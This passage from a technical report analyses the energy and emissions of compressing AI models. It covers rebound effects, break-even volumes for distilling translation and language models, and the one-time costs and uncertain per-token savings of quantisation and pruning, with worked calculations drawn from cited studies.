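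*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also found that demand was inelastic overall. But it reports some evidence of Jevons' paradox for very cheap, fast models, which people used for more tasks, with longer inputs and more repeated attempts. Compressed models are often sold in that part of the market, so their risk of rebound is probably above average. This evidence is descriptive, however, and some of those models may have become popular because they were good.

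*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) argues that rebound is already happening in AI. NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although its chips had become more efficient. Data centres' PUE has fallen while their energy use has risen. These industry-wide trends are consistent with rebound but do not prove it, because demand might have grown just as fast without the efficiency gains. Models also became more capable, which would have attracted users even if prices had not fallen.

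The opposing argument is that efficiency will grow faster than demand. Luccioni and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Patterson and others predicted that the carbon footprint of training would plateau and then shrink. They also cite Koomey and Masanet, who pointed out in 2021 that alarming forecasts of the internet's electricity use during the dot-com boom had been wrong, partly because data centres became much more efficient. The energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which supports this argument because the number of typical prompts would have to grow 33-fold to cancel the saving.

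Luccioni and colleagues reply that AI need not follow the same path as earlier technologies. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, gives a reason to doubt that it will. Much of the saving in the 2010s came from moving work from inefficient company data centres to large cloud ones, which the main AI labs already use.

Recent totals also count against the optimistic view. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the energy used per AI task is falling at an unprecedented rate, yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and their use is set to double by 2030. The IEA attributes the growth to more users and to energy-intensive uses such as agents. Demand has so far grown faster than efficiency, but these figures don't show how much of that growth resulted from efficiency gains.

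Rebound can also happen without a change in price. Fernandez and colleagues point out that if demand for AI expands to use every available resource, efficiency affects what the industry produces but no longer determines how much it consumes. The IEA reports shortages of chips and delays in connecting data centres to the grid, so some operators may already be in this position. If an operator's GPUs are always full, compressing one model frees capacity that other requests take up at once, so the data centre serves more requests but its emissions hardly change.

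A developer can't know the rebound in advance, but can publish the growth limit (2.1-fold in the example) beside X* and compare it with actual traffic growth after release. Traffic would probably have grown somewhat anyway. To estimate how much of the growth was due to compression, the developer could move some customers to the compressed model a few months before the rest and compare the two groups' usage during that time.

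## Measured break-even volumes for distillation

Until 2026, researchers who studied distillation usually measured either the one-time emissions of making the student or the emissions it saves per token, but not both. *The Green KNIGHT*, by Guta, Petrick and Polák, reports cutting translation energy by up to 98.2%, with a 9% drop in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. *The Hidden Costs of Translation Accuracy* (Vijay and Vadapalli, 2025) compares full, distilled and quantised translation models by their emissions per test run, which were 7 to 8 grams for the full model.

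Other studies examined training the student model. Jooste, Way and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation for Sustainable Neural Machine Translation*, presented distillation as a way to reduce model size and training time. Bui, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation vs. Pretraining from Scratch under a Fixed (Computation) Budget*, compared distillation with pretraining from scratch on the same computing budget. Distillation had a larger advantage when the training data could be repeated within that budget.

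One-time emissions still matter when the saving per token is very large. If two students take the same energy to make, and one saves two-thirds of the original model's energy per token while the other saves 98%, the second breaks even after only about a third fewer tokens.

### Two ways to distil a translation model

Attieh and colleagues measured both quantities. They trained models with 209 million weights to translate English into Spanish, Hindi and Icelandic, then distilled them into students with 65 million and 16 million weights. They used a single V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, in a Finnish data centre. They based their accounting on a tool described in *MLCA* (Morand, Ligozat and Névéol, 2024), which covers hardware manufacture as well as electricity.

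They tested three sequence-level and three word-level methods. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher translates every sentence in the training corpus, and the student trains on those translations. The teacher generates them token by token, typically with beam search, which extends several candidate translations at once and keeps the most probable. Most of the extra emissions therefore come from running the teacher before the student's training starts.

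In **word-level distillation**, the student learns the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. If the teacher gives 70% to one word and 20% to a synonym, the student learns both numbers, whereas a sequence-level student is trained only on the chosen word. The teacher processes the existing translation instead of generating a new one, so it can calculate the probabilities for all positions in one pass. It has to repeat that pass each time the student returns to the sentence, so the extra emissions come during the student's training. A developer can also calculate the probabilities once and store them, usually only for the most likely tokens.

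### Break-even volumes one sentence at a time

The reference in these tests is the teacher, so its training emissions cancel. The table gives the break-even volumes, in millions of output tokens, for a server that translates one sentence at a time:

| Method | 16M student: Spanish | Hindi | Icelandic | 65M student: Spanish | Hindi | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level, basic | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
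| Sequence-level, candidate closest to the human translation | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Sequence-level, poor translations replaced by human ones | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.30 |
| Word-level, basic | 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.52 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Word-level, difficult tokens only | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Word-level, teacher's most confident predictions | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 2.24 | 1.40 | 0.67 |

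The 16-million student breaks even before the 65-million one in all 18 comparisons, because it emits less per token.

For Icelandic, Attieh and colleagues report that one-time emissions make up most of the total at 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and that the teacher and the directly trained small models emit the least. At 1 million tokens, most of the teacher's total comes from serving, and a student can emit less overall. Nine of the twelve Icelandic students in the table have broken even by that volume. At 100,000 tokens, no Icelandic student has broken even, but four of the 24 Spanish and Hindi students have.

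Students of the same size and language save the same amount per token, so a lower break-even volume means lower distillation emissions. Attieh and colleagues advise developers who want low one-time emissions to avoid sequence-level methods unless they expect a quality gain or have practical reasons to use them. This advice fits most of the results for Icelandic, the only language in the first version of their paper. But in Spanish and Hindi, every sequence-level method breaks even sooner than every word-level method for a student of the same size.

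The same results also weaken Attieh and colleagues' argument that restricting access to closed models can force developers into higher emissions. Owners of these models often do not release the probabilities that word-level distillation needs, so developers have to use sequence-level methods. In the paper's measurements, this restriction would have raised emissions for most Icelandic student models, but not for the Spanish or Hindi ones.

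### What batching does to the numbers

The lowest break-even volume in the table is 37,000 tokens, about a third of a novel. To make that student, the teacher translated a training corpus of millions of sentences. The student could offset the emissions from that work so quickly only if the teacher emits far more per token when serving users than when translating training data. That is plausible, because distillation jobs normally run in large batches, while these break-even volumes assume that the server handles one sentence at a time.

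Attieh and colleagues also calculated break-even volumes for batched serving. For Icelandic, in millions of tokens, they are:

| Student and method | One sentence | Batch size 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M, word-level, basic | 0.44 | 285 | 717 | 942 | 1,180 |
| 16M, sequence-level, closest candidate | 0.60 | 387 | 974 | 1,280 | 1,600 |
| 65M, word-level, confident predictions | 0.67 | 733 | 2,340 | 1,380 | 2,510 |
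| 65M, word-level, basic | 1.00 | 1,090 | 3,490 | 2,060 | 3,750 |

The one-time emissions are the same in every column, so the whole increase comes from a smaller saving per token. The student with 16 million weights saves about 650 times less per token at a batch size of 256 than when it translates one sentence at a time. For a service that translates 10 million tokens a day, the basic word-level student with 65 million weights breaks even in about two and a half hours without batching and in 375 days at the largest batch size.

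The break-even volume for the 65-million student falls by about 40% between batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096, although Attieh and colleagues write that the volume rises with batch size for all students. Measurement error is a likely reason for the fall, since the break-even volume is very sensitive to error when the saving per token is small.

The batched figures are more realistic for a busy translation service or for documents translated overnight. For a service with little traffic, the break-even volume could be anywhere between the two extremes.

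### How far the translation results carry over

Attieh and colleagues tested how the one-time emissions change with the grid's carbon intensity, the share of time that GPUs are busy, the hardware's lifetime and the PUE. Carbon intensity had by far the largest effect, and the methods' ranking by emissions never changed. Direct training of a small model emitted the least, followed by training the teacher, word-level distillation and sequence-level distillation. However, the Spanish and Hindi break-even volumes imply that word-level distillation emitted more than sequence-level distillation.

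A dirtier grid would also raise the break-even volume, even if distillation and serving both used it. With the earlier figures for a 300-watt GPU in Finland, an hour of distillation emits about 17 grams and an hour of serving about 29. At 400 grams per kWh, they would emit 153 and 166 grams. Each hour of serving that the student avoids would then offset about 1.1 hours of distillation instead of 1.8, and the break-even volume would be roughly 60% higher.

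When Attieh and colleagues spread distillation over four GPUs, its emissions rose about threefold for the 65-million-parameter students and fivefold for the 16-million-parameter ones. Distillation finished sooner, but not by enough to offset the emissions from the extra GPUs. The break-even volumes would rise by the same factors.

A larger teacher, with 385 million weights, did not translate any better. A developer who had deployed it would calculate a bigger saving from distillation, but part of that saving would come from replacing a model that was larger than necessary.

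Attieh and colleagues trained each student only once, so they cannot tell how much of the quality differences is due to chance. They also did not test languages with very little training data, where the teacher would probably be weaker.

### Distilling from an existing language model

Attieh and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen3 language models. The teachers have 8 billion and 4 billion weights, and the student has 0.6 billion. They sampled 100,000 sentence pairs per language and trained the student with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For word-level distillation, they stored the teacher's 20 likeliest tokens at each position. The teacher's own training is left out, so the one-time emissions consist of running the teacher and training the student:

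| Teacher | Language | Method | Running the teacher | Training the student | COMET: student / teacher | Break-even (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Spanish | Sequence-level | 1,048 g | 19 g | 77.9 / 86.3 | 12.3 |
| 8B | Spanish | Word-level | 1,048 g | 92 g | 80.8 / 86.3 | 13.2 |
| 8B | Icelandic | Sequence-level | 854 g | 49 g | 48.2 / 51.8 | 10.5 |
| 8B | Icelandic | Word-level | 854 g | 80 g | 48.0 / 51.8 | 10.8 |
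| 4B | Spanish | Sequence-level | 983 g | 17 g | 78.0 / 85.4 | 11.1 |
| 4B | Spanish | Word-level | 983 g | 97 g | 80.1 / 85.4 | 11.9 |
| 4B | Icelandic | Sequence-level | 757 g | 26 g | 39.0 / 42.4 | 8.7 |
| 4B | Icelandic | Word-level | 757 g | 81 g | 46.4 / 42.4 | 9.3 |

Running the teacher accounts for 90 to 98% of the one-time emissions. Dividing the one-time emissions by the break-even volume gives a saving of 86 grams per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 90 grams for the 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller teacher therefore seems to emit slightly more per token than the larger one. This could happen if the GPU handled very few requests at a time, because it would then spend much of its time on steps that take about as long for either model.

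Batching would probably raise these break-even volumes much less than it did for the smaller translation models, as long as the developer also ran the teacher in batches during distillation. Suppose batching cuts emissions per token 50-fold, both for serving and for producing the training data, but doesn't change the emissions from training the student. For Spanish with the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the break-even volume would rise from 12 million to 23 million tokens for sequence-level distillation, and from 13 million to 65 million for word-level.

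Differences in quality between students and teachers make the break-even volumes harder to use. The Spanish students score 5 to 8 points below their teachers, and a developer who needs the 8-billion-parameter teacher's quality in Spanish cannot use any of these volumes. In Icelandic the gap is smaller, and one student scores higher than its teacher, but the teachers score only 42 and 52. Before distillation, the student model scored 76.1 in Spanish and 28.3 in Icelandic.

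### Where the energy goes in distilling OLMo 2

Lambert and Luccioni measured how much energy each stage of distillation uses. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and the students were OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters that the Allen Institute had already pretrained. All the work ran on one H100 GPU. They read the GPU's power every half second, estimated the CPU's energy, and repeated each run two or three times. The tasks were following instructions, mathematics and programming.

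They compared three ways of fine-tuning each student: directly on the original training answers, on the teacher's stored probabilities (the 100 likeliest tokens at each position), or on answers that the teacher had written. The quality score is the student's average result on five benchmarks as a fraction of the teacher's. Energy is in kWh:

| Student | Trained on | Teacher's work | Student's training | Data preparation and tests | Total | Quality |
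|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Original answers | 0 | 6.30 | 0.70 | 7.00 | 0.69 |
| 1B | Teacher's probabilities | 11.00 | 5.20 | 0.70 | 16.90 | 0.70 |
| 1B | Teacher's answers | 10.60 | 5.35 | 0.70 | 16.65 | 0.71 |
| 7B | Original answers | 0 | 18.45 | 1.05 | 19.50 | 0.90 |
| 7B | Teacher's probabilities | 11.00 | 16.35 | 1.05 | 28.40 | 0.78 |
| 7B | Teacher's answers | 10.60 | 16.60 | 1.05 | 28.25 | 0.79 |
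| 13B | Original answers | 0 | 33.15 | 1.45 | 34.60 | 0.99 |
| 13B | Teacher's probabilities | 11.00 | 30.05 | 1.45 | 42.50 | 0.82 |
| 13B | Teacher's answers | 10.60 | 28.65 | 1.45 | 40.70 | 0.85 |

Distilling the smallest student takes 2.4 times as much energy as fine-tuning it directly, and raises its quality by only 0.01 or 0.02. The teacher does the same amount of computation whatever the student's size, so the ratio falls to about 1.2 for the largest student. But at 7 and 13 billion weights, the distilled students are clearly worse than the directly trained ones.

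The average doesn't show how results differ between tasks. The distilled 7-billion students score 76 and 77 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the directly trained one scores 74. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the distilled students score 55 and the directly trained one scores 69. A developer who only needs arithmetic might prefer a distilled student, although its two- or three-point lead on GSM8K could be due to chance.

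The "direct" baseline is also partly distillation, because its mathematics data, OpenR1-Math-220k, contain solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 model. Lambert and Luccioni treat those solutions as given and leave out the energy R1 used to write them. This is the right comparison for a developer who can download the data, but it does not show whether a developer without such data would use less energy by paying people to write the answers or by running a model.

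The energy use of that method depended most on the length and number of the teacher's answers. Longer answers improved quality, but with diminishing returns. Reducing the number of prompts from about 7,000 to 3,500 lowered energy use and kept quality comparable. Even if the teacher's work fell by half, distilling the 1-billion-parameter student would take 11.4 kWh, compared with 7.0 kWh for direct training.

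The teacher may also have run inefficiently. With 7,000 prompts and at most 1,024 tokens per answer, it generated at most about 7.2 million tokens, so it used at least 5.3 joules per token. Larger batches would probably use less energy.

### How many students must share the teacher's work

If a lab trains N students from one set of outputs, distillation uses less energy overall when:

teacher's work + N × training per distilled student < N × training per direct student

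On the figures in the table above, the reuse threshold N* (the teacher's work divided by the training energy saved per student) is:

| Student | Teacher's probabilities | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 11.00 ÷ 1.10 = 10.0 | 10.60 ÷ 0.95 = 11.2 |
| 7B | 11.00 ÷ 2.10 = 5.2 | 10.60 ÷ 1.85 = 5.7 |
| 13B | 11.00 ÷ 3.10 = 3.5 | 10.60 ÷ 4.50 = 2.4 |

Lambert and Luccioni give the same values, rounded, except the last, which is misprinted as 23. The thresholds fall as the student models get larger, as Lambert and Luccioni describe in their text.

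The thresholds for the two larger sizes are less useful than they look, because the distilled students are worse than the ones they replace. Quality is about equal only at 1 billion weights, where a lab needs to train 10 or 12 students to break even. Training one student of each size from the same teacher-written answers does not break even, because it saves 7.3 kWh of student training while the teacher uses 10.6 kWh.

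Research teams often train many versions of a model while looking for good settings. The whole study used about 2,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 1,300 kWh, compared with 235 kWh for running each of the nine pipelines once. A team that experiments this much would easily reach the break-even thresholds. But a developer who needs only one student and no experimentation saves energy by training it directly.

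### Replacing a larger model with an OLMo 2 student

A student can also save energy by replacing a larger model that already serves users. Lambert and Luccioni estimated serving energy from their benchmark tests, at 0.27 joules per token for the 1-billion model, 0.68 for the 7-billion model and 1.44 for the 13-billion model. Their formula then gives a break-even volume in tokens. If a 1-billion student distilled on the teacher's probabilities replaces an existing 7-billion model:

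- Making the student takes 16.9 × 3.6 million = 60.8 million joules.
- It saves 0.68 − 0.27 = 0.41 joules per token.
- It breaks even after 60.8 million ÷ 0.41 = about 148 million tokens.

The same calculation works for other replacements:

| New model | Replaces | Energy to make | Break-even | Quality: new / replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, distilled | 7B | 16.9 kWh | 148 million | 0.70 / 0.90 |
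| 1B, trained directly | 7B | 7.0 kWh | 61 million | 0.69 / 0.90 |
| 7B, distilled | 13B | 28.4 kWh | 135 million | 0.78 / 0.99 |
| 7B, trained directly | 13B | 19.5 kWh | 92 million | 0.90 / 0.99 |

None of the new models matches the quality of the one it replaces, so these cases are illustrations, not recommendations. In both cases, the directly trained model breaks even sooner than the distilled one, and at 7 billion weights its quality is also better. The serving figures are rough because the tests processed existing text one example at a time instead of serving real requests. The figures also leave out cooling and hardware manufacture.

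The paper's main results list 0.84 joules per token for training the 1-billion model directly. This is the energy of the whole pipeline divided by the number of tokens it processed, not the energy used to serve a token, so using it in the break-even formula would give a meaningless volume.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Attieh and colleagues conclude that distillation lowers emissions once a model has enough users, and Lambert and Luccioni that it often uses more energy than direct training. The two conclusions are compatible because the studies compare the student with different models:

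| | Translation models | OLMo 2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The teacher, serving users | A directly trained model of the student's size |
| Where the saving comes from | Serving | Training the student |
| Unit of the break-even | Tokens served | Students trained |
| What they measure | CO2e, including hardware manufacture | Electricity for the processors |

The break-even volume depends heavily on which model the student is compared with, as a rough extrapolation shows. If energy per token rises in proportion to size above 13 billion weights, the 32-billion OLMo 2 teacher would use about 3.5 joules per token. The distilled 1-billion student would then break even with its teacher after about 19 million tokens, not far from the 9 to 13 million for Qwen3, but it would never break even with a directly trained model of its own size.

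The studies agree that training a model of the student's size directly uses less energy or emits less than distilling one. They differ on whether distillation improves quality. The Qwen3 students improved on their starting scores by 2 to 20 points, but the study does not compare them with students fine-tuned on the human translations. The OLMo 2 students gained almost nothing from the teacher at the smallest size and lost quality at the larger ones.

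### Shortening the reasoning that a student copies

Distillation uses more energy when the teacher reasons at length before answering, because the student trains on all of that text and learns to write as much itself. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested whether shortening the text first would help. Two teachers, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each wrote about 283,000 correct solutions. Two other models then shortened the reasoning to 9–21% of its original length, and students with 0.8 to 20 billion weights trained on the full or shortened versions.

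Training on shortened reasoning took 12 to 30% as many tokens as training on the full text and was 2.0 to 7.6 times faster. Students trained this way also wrote reasoning that was 3 to 19 times shorter. However, students trained on the full text were the most accurate in every configuration. For a Qwen3.5 student with 9 billion weights, accuracy fell from 86.6% with the full text to 83.4% with text shortened by one rewriting model and 81.7% with the other.

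Griot and colleagues report time and tokens but not energy, so the energy figures here, which are for the Qwen teacher, are rough estimates. The rewriting model reads about 610 million tokens of reasoning and writes about 77 million, which takes about 270 kWh on the default values in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. Shortening the text cut training of an 8-billion-weight student from 3.1 hours to 0.9, which saved about 12 kWh if the training used eight 700-watt GPUs. This saving is far too small to offset the rewriting for one student, but several students can share the shortened text, as they did in this study.

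Shorter answers are a more promising way to offset the energy used for rewriting. Rewriting shortens the average reasoning text from about 2,150 tokens to 270. If the student's reasoning shortens by the same amount and it uses 0.68 joules per token, as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model did, each answer saves about 0.36 watt-hours. The rewriting then breaks even after roughly 760,000 answers.

The saving also depends on how reliably the student ends its answers. Griot and colleagues limited each answer to 8,192 tokens. One 0.8-billion-parameter student, trained on shortened reasoning, reached the limit on 23% of questions, although its typical answer was short. Those answers alone add about 1,900 tokens to the average per question, almost as many as the full reasoning that the shortened version was meant to replace.

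## Quantisation and pruning: one-time cost, savings and missing measurements

Quantising a finished model requires no teacher model and often no training, so its one-time emissions are usually far lower than those of distillation. Pruning takes more energy than quantisation because developers normally fine-tune the model afterwards to restore its quality. For both methods, it is harder to determine whether the compressed model saves any energy in use.

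### Quantising a finished model

Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. The simplest way to store them in 4 bits is to round them. Software splits the weights into groups, often of 32 to 128, sets a scale for each group from its largest weight, and rounds every weight to the nearest of the 16 values that 4 bits allow.

Simple rounding treats all weights alike, although some affect the output much more than others. More careful methods first run a small calibration set, often about 128 pieces of text, through the model. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) describes two common ones. AWQ finds the roughly 1% of channels (rows or columns of weights) where rounding would do the most damage. It scales them up before rounding, which makes the error smaller relative to the weights, and reverses the scaling elsewhere in the model. GPTQ rounds a few weights at a time, calculates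 how much this changes the layer's output, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

Researchers often publish how long quantisation takes but rarely how much energy it uses. Multiplying the runtime by the GPU's rated power gives an upper bound on the GPU's electricity use. The table gives this bound for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using runtimes from *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026), *OSAQ* (2026), *SignRot* (2026) and *REAL-Q* (2026). It assumes 400 watts for an A100, 600 for an RTX Pro 6000 and 300 for half of an Intel data-centre GPU.

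| Method | Published runtime | Processor | GPU energy, at most | Runtime from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding only | Under 1 minute | Half an Intel GPU | 0.005 kWh | *When Calibration Data Matter* |
| AWQ | 20 minutes | Half an Intel GPU | 0.1 kWh | *When Calibration Data Matter* |
| GPTQ | 22 minutes | A100 | 0.15 kWh | *OSAQ* |
| SpinQuant, then GPTQ | 1.5 hours | A100 | 0.6 kWh | *SignRot* |
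| REAL-Q | 8.4 GPU-hours | RTX Pro 6000 | 5 kWh | *REAL-Q* |
| AQLM | 6 to 24 hours | Half an Intel GPU | 1.8 to 7.2 kWh | *When Calibration Data Matter* |

The last three methods take longer because they optimise or learn something extra, such as a rotation of the weights (SpinQuant) or a codebook for storing them (AQLM). The Intel runtimes are for 2-bit versions. Including the rest of the server and the data centre would roughly double the energy in every row.

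Quantisation sometimes takes more energy than this. *GPTQ-2D* (2026) estimates that an existing 2-bit method, YAQA, would take 8.6 days to quantise a 70-billion-weight model on an RTX A6000. At that GPU's rated 300 watts, this would use up to 62 kWh, more than Lambert and Luccioni measured for distilling their 13-billion-weight student. The paper's own method takes 1.6 hours, or about 0.5 kWh.

Testing can also take more energy than quantising. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports about 12 GPU-hours for quantising 11 models and about 90 for evaluating them, although the evaluations also covered versions quantised earlier.

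### Pruning, and training with quantisation built in

*Model Compression in Practice* (Hohman, Kery et al., 2024), based on interviews with 30 Apple engineers, explains that pruning scattered weights makes a model much smaller but often hardly faster, because most processors handle the resulting gaps slowly. Removing whole structures, such as layers or channels, does speed the model up, but developers can remove less before quality suffers.

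The developer then fine-tunes the pruned model. *AgenticPruner* (2026) reports 195 GPU-hours for four pruning experiments, with fine-tuning taking 65.5% of the GPU time. At the GPU's rated 700 watts, that is 137 kWh, or about 34 kWh per experiment. The closest direct measurement for a language model is 18.45 kWh, which Lambert and Luccioni recorded for fine-tuning an unpruned 7-billion-weight model. This energy use is over 100 times the bound for GPTQ, though fine-tuning a pruned model would use somewhat less.

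Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. *REAL-Q* describes this as taking orders of magnitude more compute than quantising a finished model. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026) gives a modelled estimate of about 1,700 kWh, or 1/755 of the energy used to train GPT-3, for its whole research programme on models with under 100 million weights. It doesn't give the energy needed to make one model, and the total includes training that a developer might have done anyway. If the model needs training in any case, only the extra energy for simulating the rounding counts towards the break-even, whereas all of the retraining energy counts if the developer retrains a finished model.

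### A break-even volume for 4-bit quantisation

*OSAQ* reports both a quantisation time and a speed-up for Llama 2 7B on the same type of GPU. GPTQ took 22 minutes, and 4-bit weights cut the time to generate a token from 10.8 to 5.71 milliseconds. If the GPU draws the same power throughout, power cancels out:

- Quantising takes 22 × 60 = 1,320 seconds.
- Each token saves 10.8 − 5.71 = 5.09 milliseconds.
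- X* = 1,320 ÷ 0.00509 = about 260,000 tokens, the length of two or three novels.

These speeds are typical of a GPU that serves one request at a time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much batching changes the energy per token. Running the 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 took 4.03 joules per output token for single requests and 0.091 joules in batches of 64. The next table combines those figures with GPTQ's 0.15 kWh (528,000 joules) and three possible savings:

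| Saving per token | One request at a time | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 340,000 tokens | 15 million |
| 20% | 660,000 tokens | 29 million |
| 5% | 2.6 million | 116 million |
| Zero or negative | Never | Never |

The largest saving comes from *LLM Size Reduction & Carbon Footprint* (Dosquet, 2025), a master's thesis that measured four models before and after 4-bit quantisation. The 20% figure is close to the best result Wu and colleagues report for a 4-bit model with 7 billion weights, and the 5% figure is illustrative. The inputs come from different machines, so the break-even volumes are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

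A service that handles 10 million tokens a day would reach even the highest volume in under 12 days. Many developers download a version that someone else has quantised, which reduces their own one-time emissions almost to zero. For pruning, with 18.45 kWh of fine-tuning and a 20% saving, the same calculation gives 82 million tokens for single requests and 3.6 billion in batches of 64.

The decision whether to quantise a model will therefore usually depend on the saving rather than the one-time cost. The saving can be negative, as on the second of Dosquet's two machines, where 4-bit quantisation raised energy use by 26%.

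### Why quantisation can raise energy use

Quantisation reduces the data a processor reads from memory. But many methods convert the weights back to 16 or 32 bits before the arithmetic, and the conversion takes time and energy.

*To Compress, or Not to Compress* (Qin, Ren and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of image-recognition models and a translation model on the Jetson TX2, a small board for robots and cameras. Storing the image models' weights in 6 to 16 bits instead of 32 shrank the models by 50 to 81% but raised energy use by 34 to 55%. Converting values back to 32 bits took 30 to 50% of the running time, and the board's low-precision arithmetic was not fast enough to make up for it. Pruning, which added no such step, cut energy use by about 15% for one image model, over 40% for another and about 50% for the translation model.

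Current processors can do low-precision arithmetic faster, but only if the software uses it. Vallecillos-Ruiz, d'Aloisio and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs*, tested 13 configurations on six language models that repaired faulty code. They used NVIDIA's GH200 data-centre processor, standard software with default settings, and one request at a time. Every configuration raised energy use, by between 14% and more than 1,500%, although some cut memory use by up to 85%. de Reus, Oprescu and Zuidema (2024), in *An exploration of the effect of quantisation on energy consumption*, also found increases in energy use on an A100. Their 8-bit version of a small coding model generated 6 tokens a second, compared with 46 for the original.

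A quantised model can draw less power and still use more energy if it runs longer. In *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025), the 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B typically drew 39% less power than the 16-bit version, but it ran so much longer that the 16-bit version used about 23% less energy. The 4-bit version used about 4.5 times as much energy as the 16-bit one.

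Other tests found large savings. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) measured about 30% less energy per token for Llama 3 405B in an 8-bit format than in a 16-bit one, under both light and heavy loads. Basta compared ten methods and found savings of up to 75% with two 8-bit libraries that combine conversion and multiplication in one step. Results for 4-bit methods were inconsistent. Savings were greatest for long inputs and short outputs, which may partly explain why de Reus and colleagues, who generated 128 to 256 tokens from short prompts, found the opposite with one of the same libraries.

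Basta's 75% saving is also relative to 32-bit weights. Most developers would otherwise serve the model in 16 bits, so 16 bits is the right reference, and the saving against it would be smaller. The serving system matters even more. In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), a request to an 8-billion-weight Llama model used 0.12 watt-hours with 32-bit weights and no batching. With 16-bit weights, better serving software and evenly spaced requests, it used 0.0011 watt-hours, about 110 times less. A developer should make these changes before measuring how much more quantisation saves.

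### How the saving changes with load

Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of quantisation on an H100, using a 16-bit reference and serving software designed for batching. Their FUEL method counts only tokens that meet limits on quality and speed.

The first was 4-bit AWQ, which compresses only the weights. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, it cut emissions by more than 20% at one request a second with a fairly strict quality limit. Part of this saving came from slightly better answers, which meant more tokens met the limit. The saving shrank as requests became more frequent. For the 14-billion-weight model, AWQ lowered emissions under a loose quality limit and raised them under a strict one. For the 32-billion-weight model, it never lowered them.

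Smaller weights help most at low traffic, when the GPU spends most of its time reading them from memory. At high traffic, it spends more time on arithmetic, which AWQ does not speed up, and converting the weights back to 16 bits adds work.

The second method, W8A8, stores both the weights and the activations (the model's intermediate values) in 8 bits, which makes the arithmetic itself less demanding. It lowered emissions at every request rate. With a strict quality limit, it saved about 5% for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and over 15% for the same-sized Llama 2 model. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a 5% difference could be partly noise. Their summary that quantisation greatly lowers emissions, especially for larger models, fits W8A8 but not AWQ.

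Tests of single requests can also miss the larger batches that smaller weights allow by freeing memory. According to *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025), a 13-billion-weight model leaves about 12 GB of an A100's memory free for requests when its weights are stored in 16 bits, and about 30 GB in 4 bits.

### When the compressed model answers differently

A saving per token carries over in full to each accepted answer only if answers don't get longer or worse. Suppose quantisation saves 20% of the energy per token, but answers become 10% longer and the share that users accept falls from 95% to 90%. Energy per accepted answer is then 0.8 × 1.1 × 95 ÷ 90 = 0.93 of the original, so the saving is only 7%, and the break-even volume, counted in accepted answers, nearly triples. If answers became 25% longer, the saving would disappear even with no loss of quality. The 4-bit database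 agent described earlier is a real example of such a reversal.

Average scores can hide changes in what a model does well. In one benchmark from the code-repair tests, Llama 3 8B fixed 61 bugs and a 4-bit version fixed 58, but only 29 bugs were fixed by both. In 11 of 12 comparisons, at least one quantised version fixed more bugs than the original, although the best of 13 attempts will sometimes beat the original by chance. One 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model fixed no bugs, while the original fixed 80. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* argues that good quality scores do not show that a quantised model is still safe, so the minimum standard for a comparison may need to include a safety test.

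Pruning has the same problem. De Reus and colleagues removed the last layers of their coding models one at a time until the models solved no test problems. Energy use fell, but energy per correct answer rises without limit as accuracy approaches zero.

### Compressing a model twice

Developers can combine methods, for example by distilling a student and then quantising it. Each step should be compared with the best model available without that step. In the earlier worked example, distillation used 500 kWh and cut energy from 0.6 to 0.2 joules per token. Suppose quantising the student takes 0.15 kWh and saves another 20%, bringing the energy to 0.16 joules:

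- Compared with the teacher, the quantised student saves 0.44 joules per token, and the 0.15 kWh appears to break even after 1.2 million tokens.
- Compared with the student, quantisation saves 0.04 joules, and the true figure is 13 million.

The first comparison counts savings from distillation as savings from quantisation, so quantisation could look worthwhile even if it raised the student's energy use.

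The same reasoning makes distillation look less attractive if the developer could simply quantise the teacher. If quantisation also cuts the teacher's energy use by 20%, the teacher uses 0.48 joules per token, and the quantised student saves 0.32 joules per token over it instead of 0.4. Distillation's break-even volume then rises from 4.5 billion to 5.6 billion tokens. It makes sense to try quantisation first because it takes less energy up front.

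### Which break-even volumes rest on measurements

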